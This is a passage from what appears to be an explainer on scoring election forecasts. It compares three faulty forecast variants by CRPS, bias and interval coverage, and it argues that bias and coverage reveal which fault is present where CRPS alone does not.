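| Every estimate 1.7 points too Democratic | 1.96 | -1.7 | 3.4 | 85% |
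| Intervals twice as wide | 1.97 | 0 | 3.0 | 99.9% |
| Intervals a third as wide | 1.96 | 0 | 3.0 | 42% |

All three faults raise the CRPS by about the same amount, but they need different repairs. A developer who saw only the CRPS would know something was wrong but could easily widen intervals that were already too wide. With both bias and coverage, the developer can identify the fault in each row.
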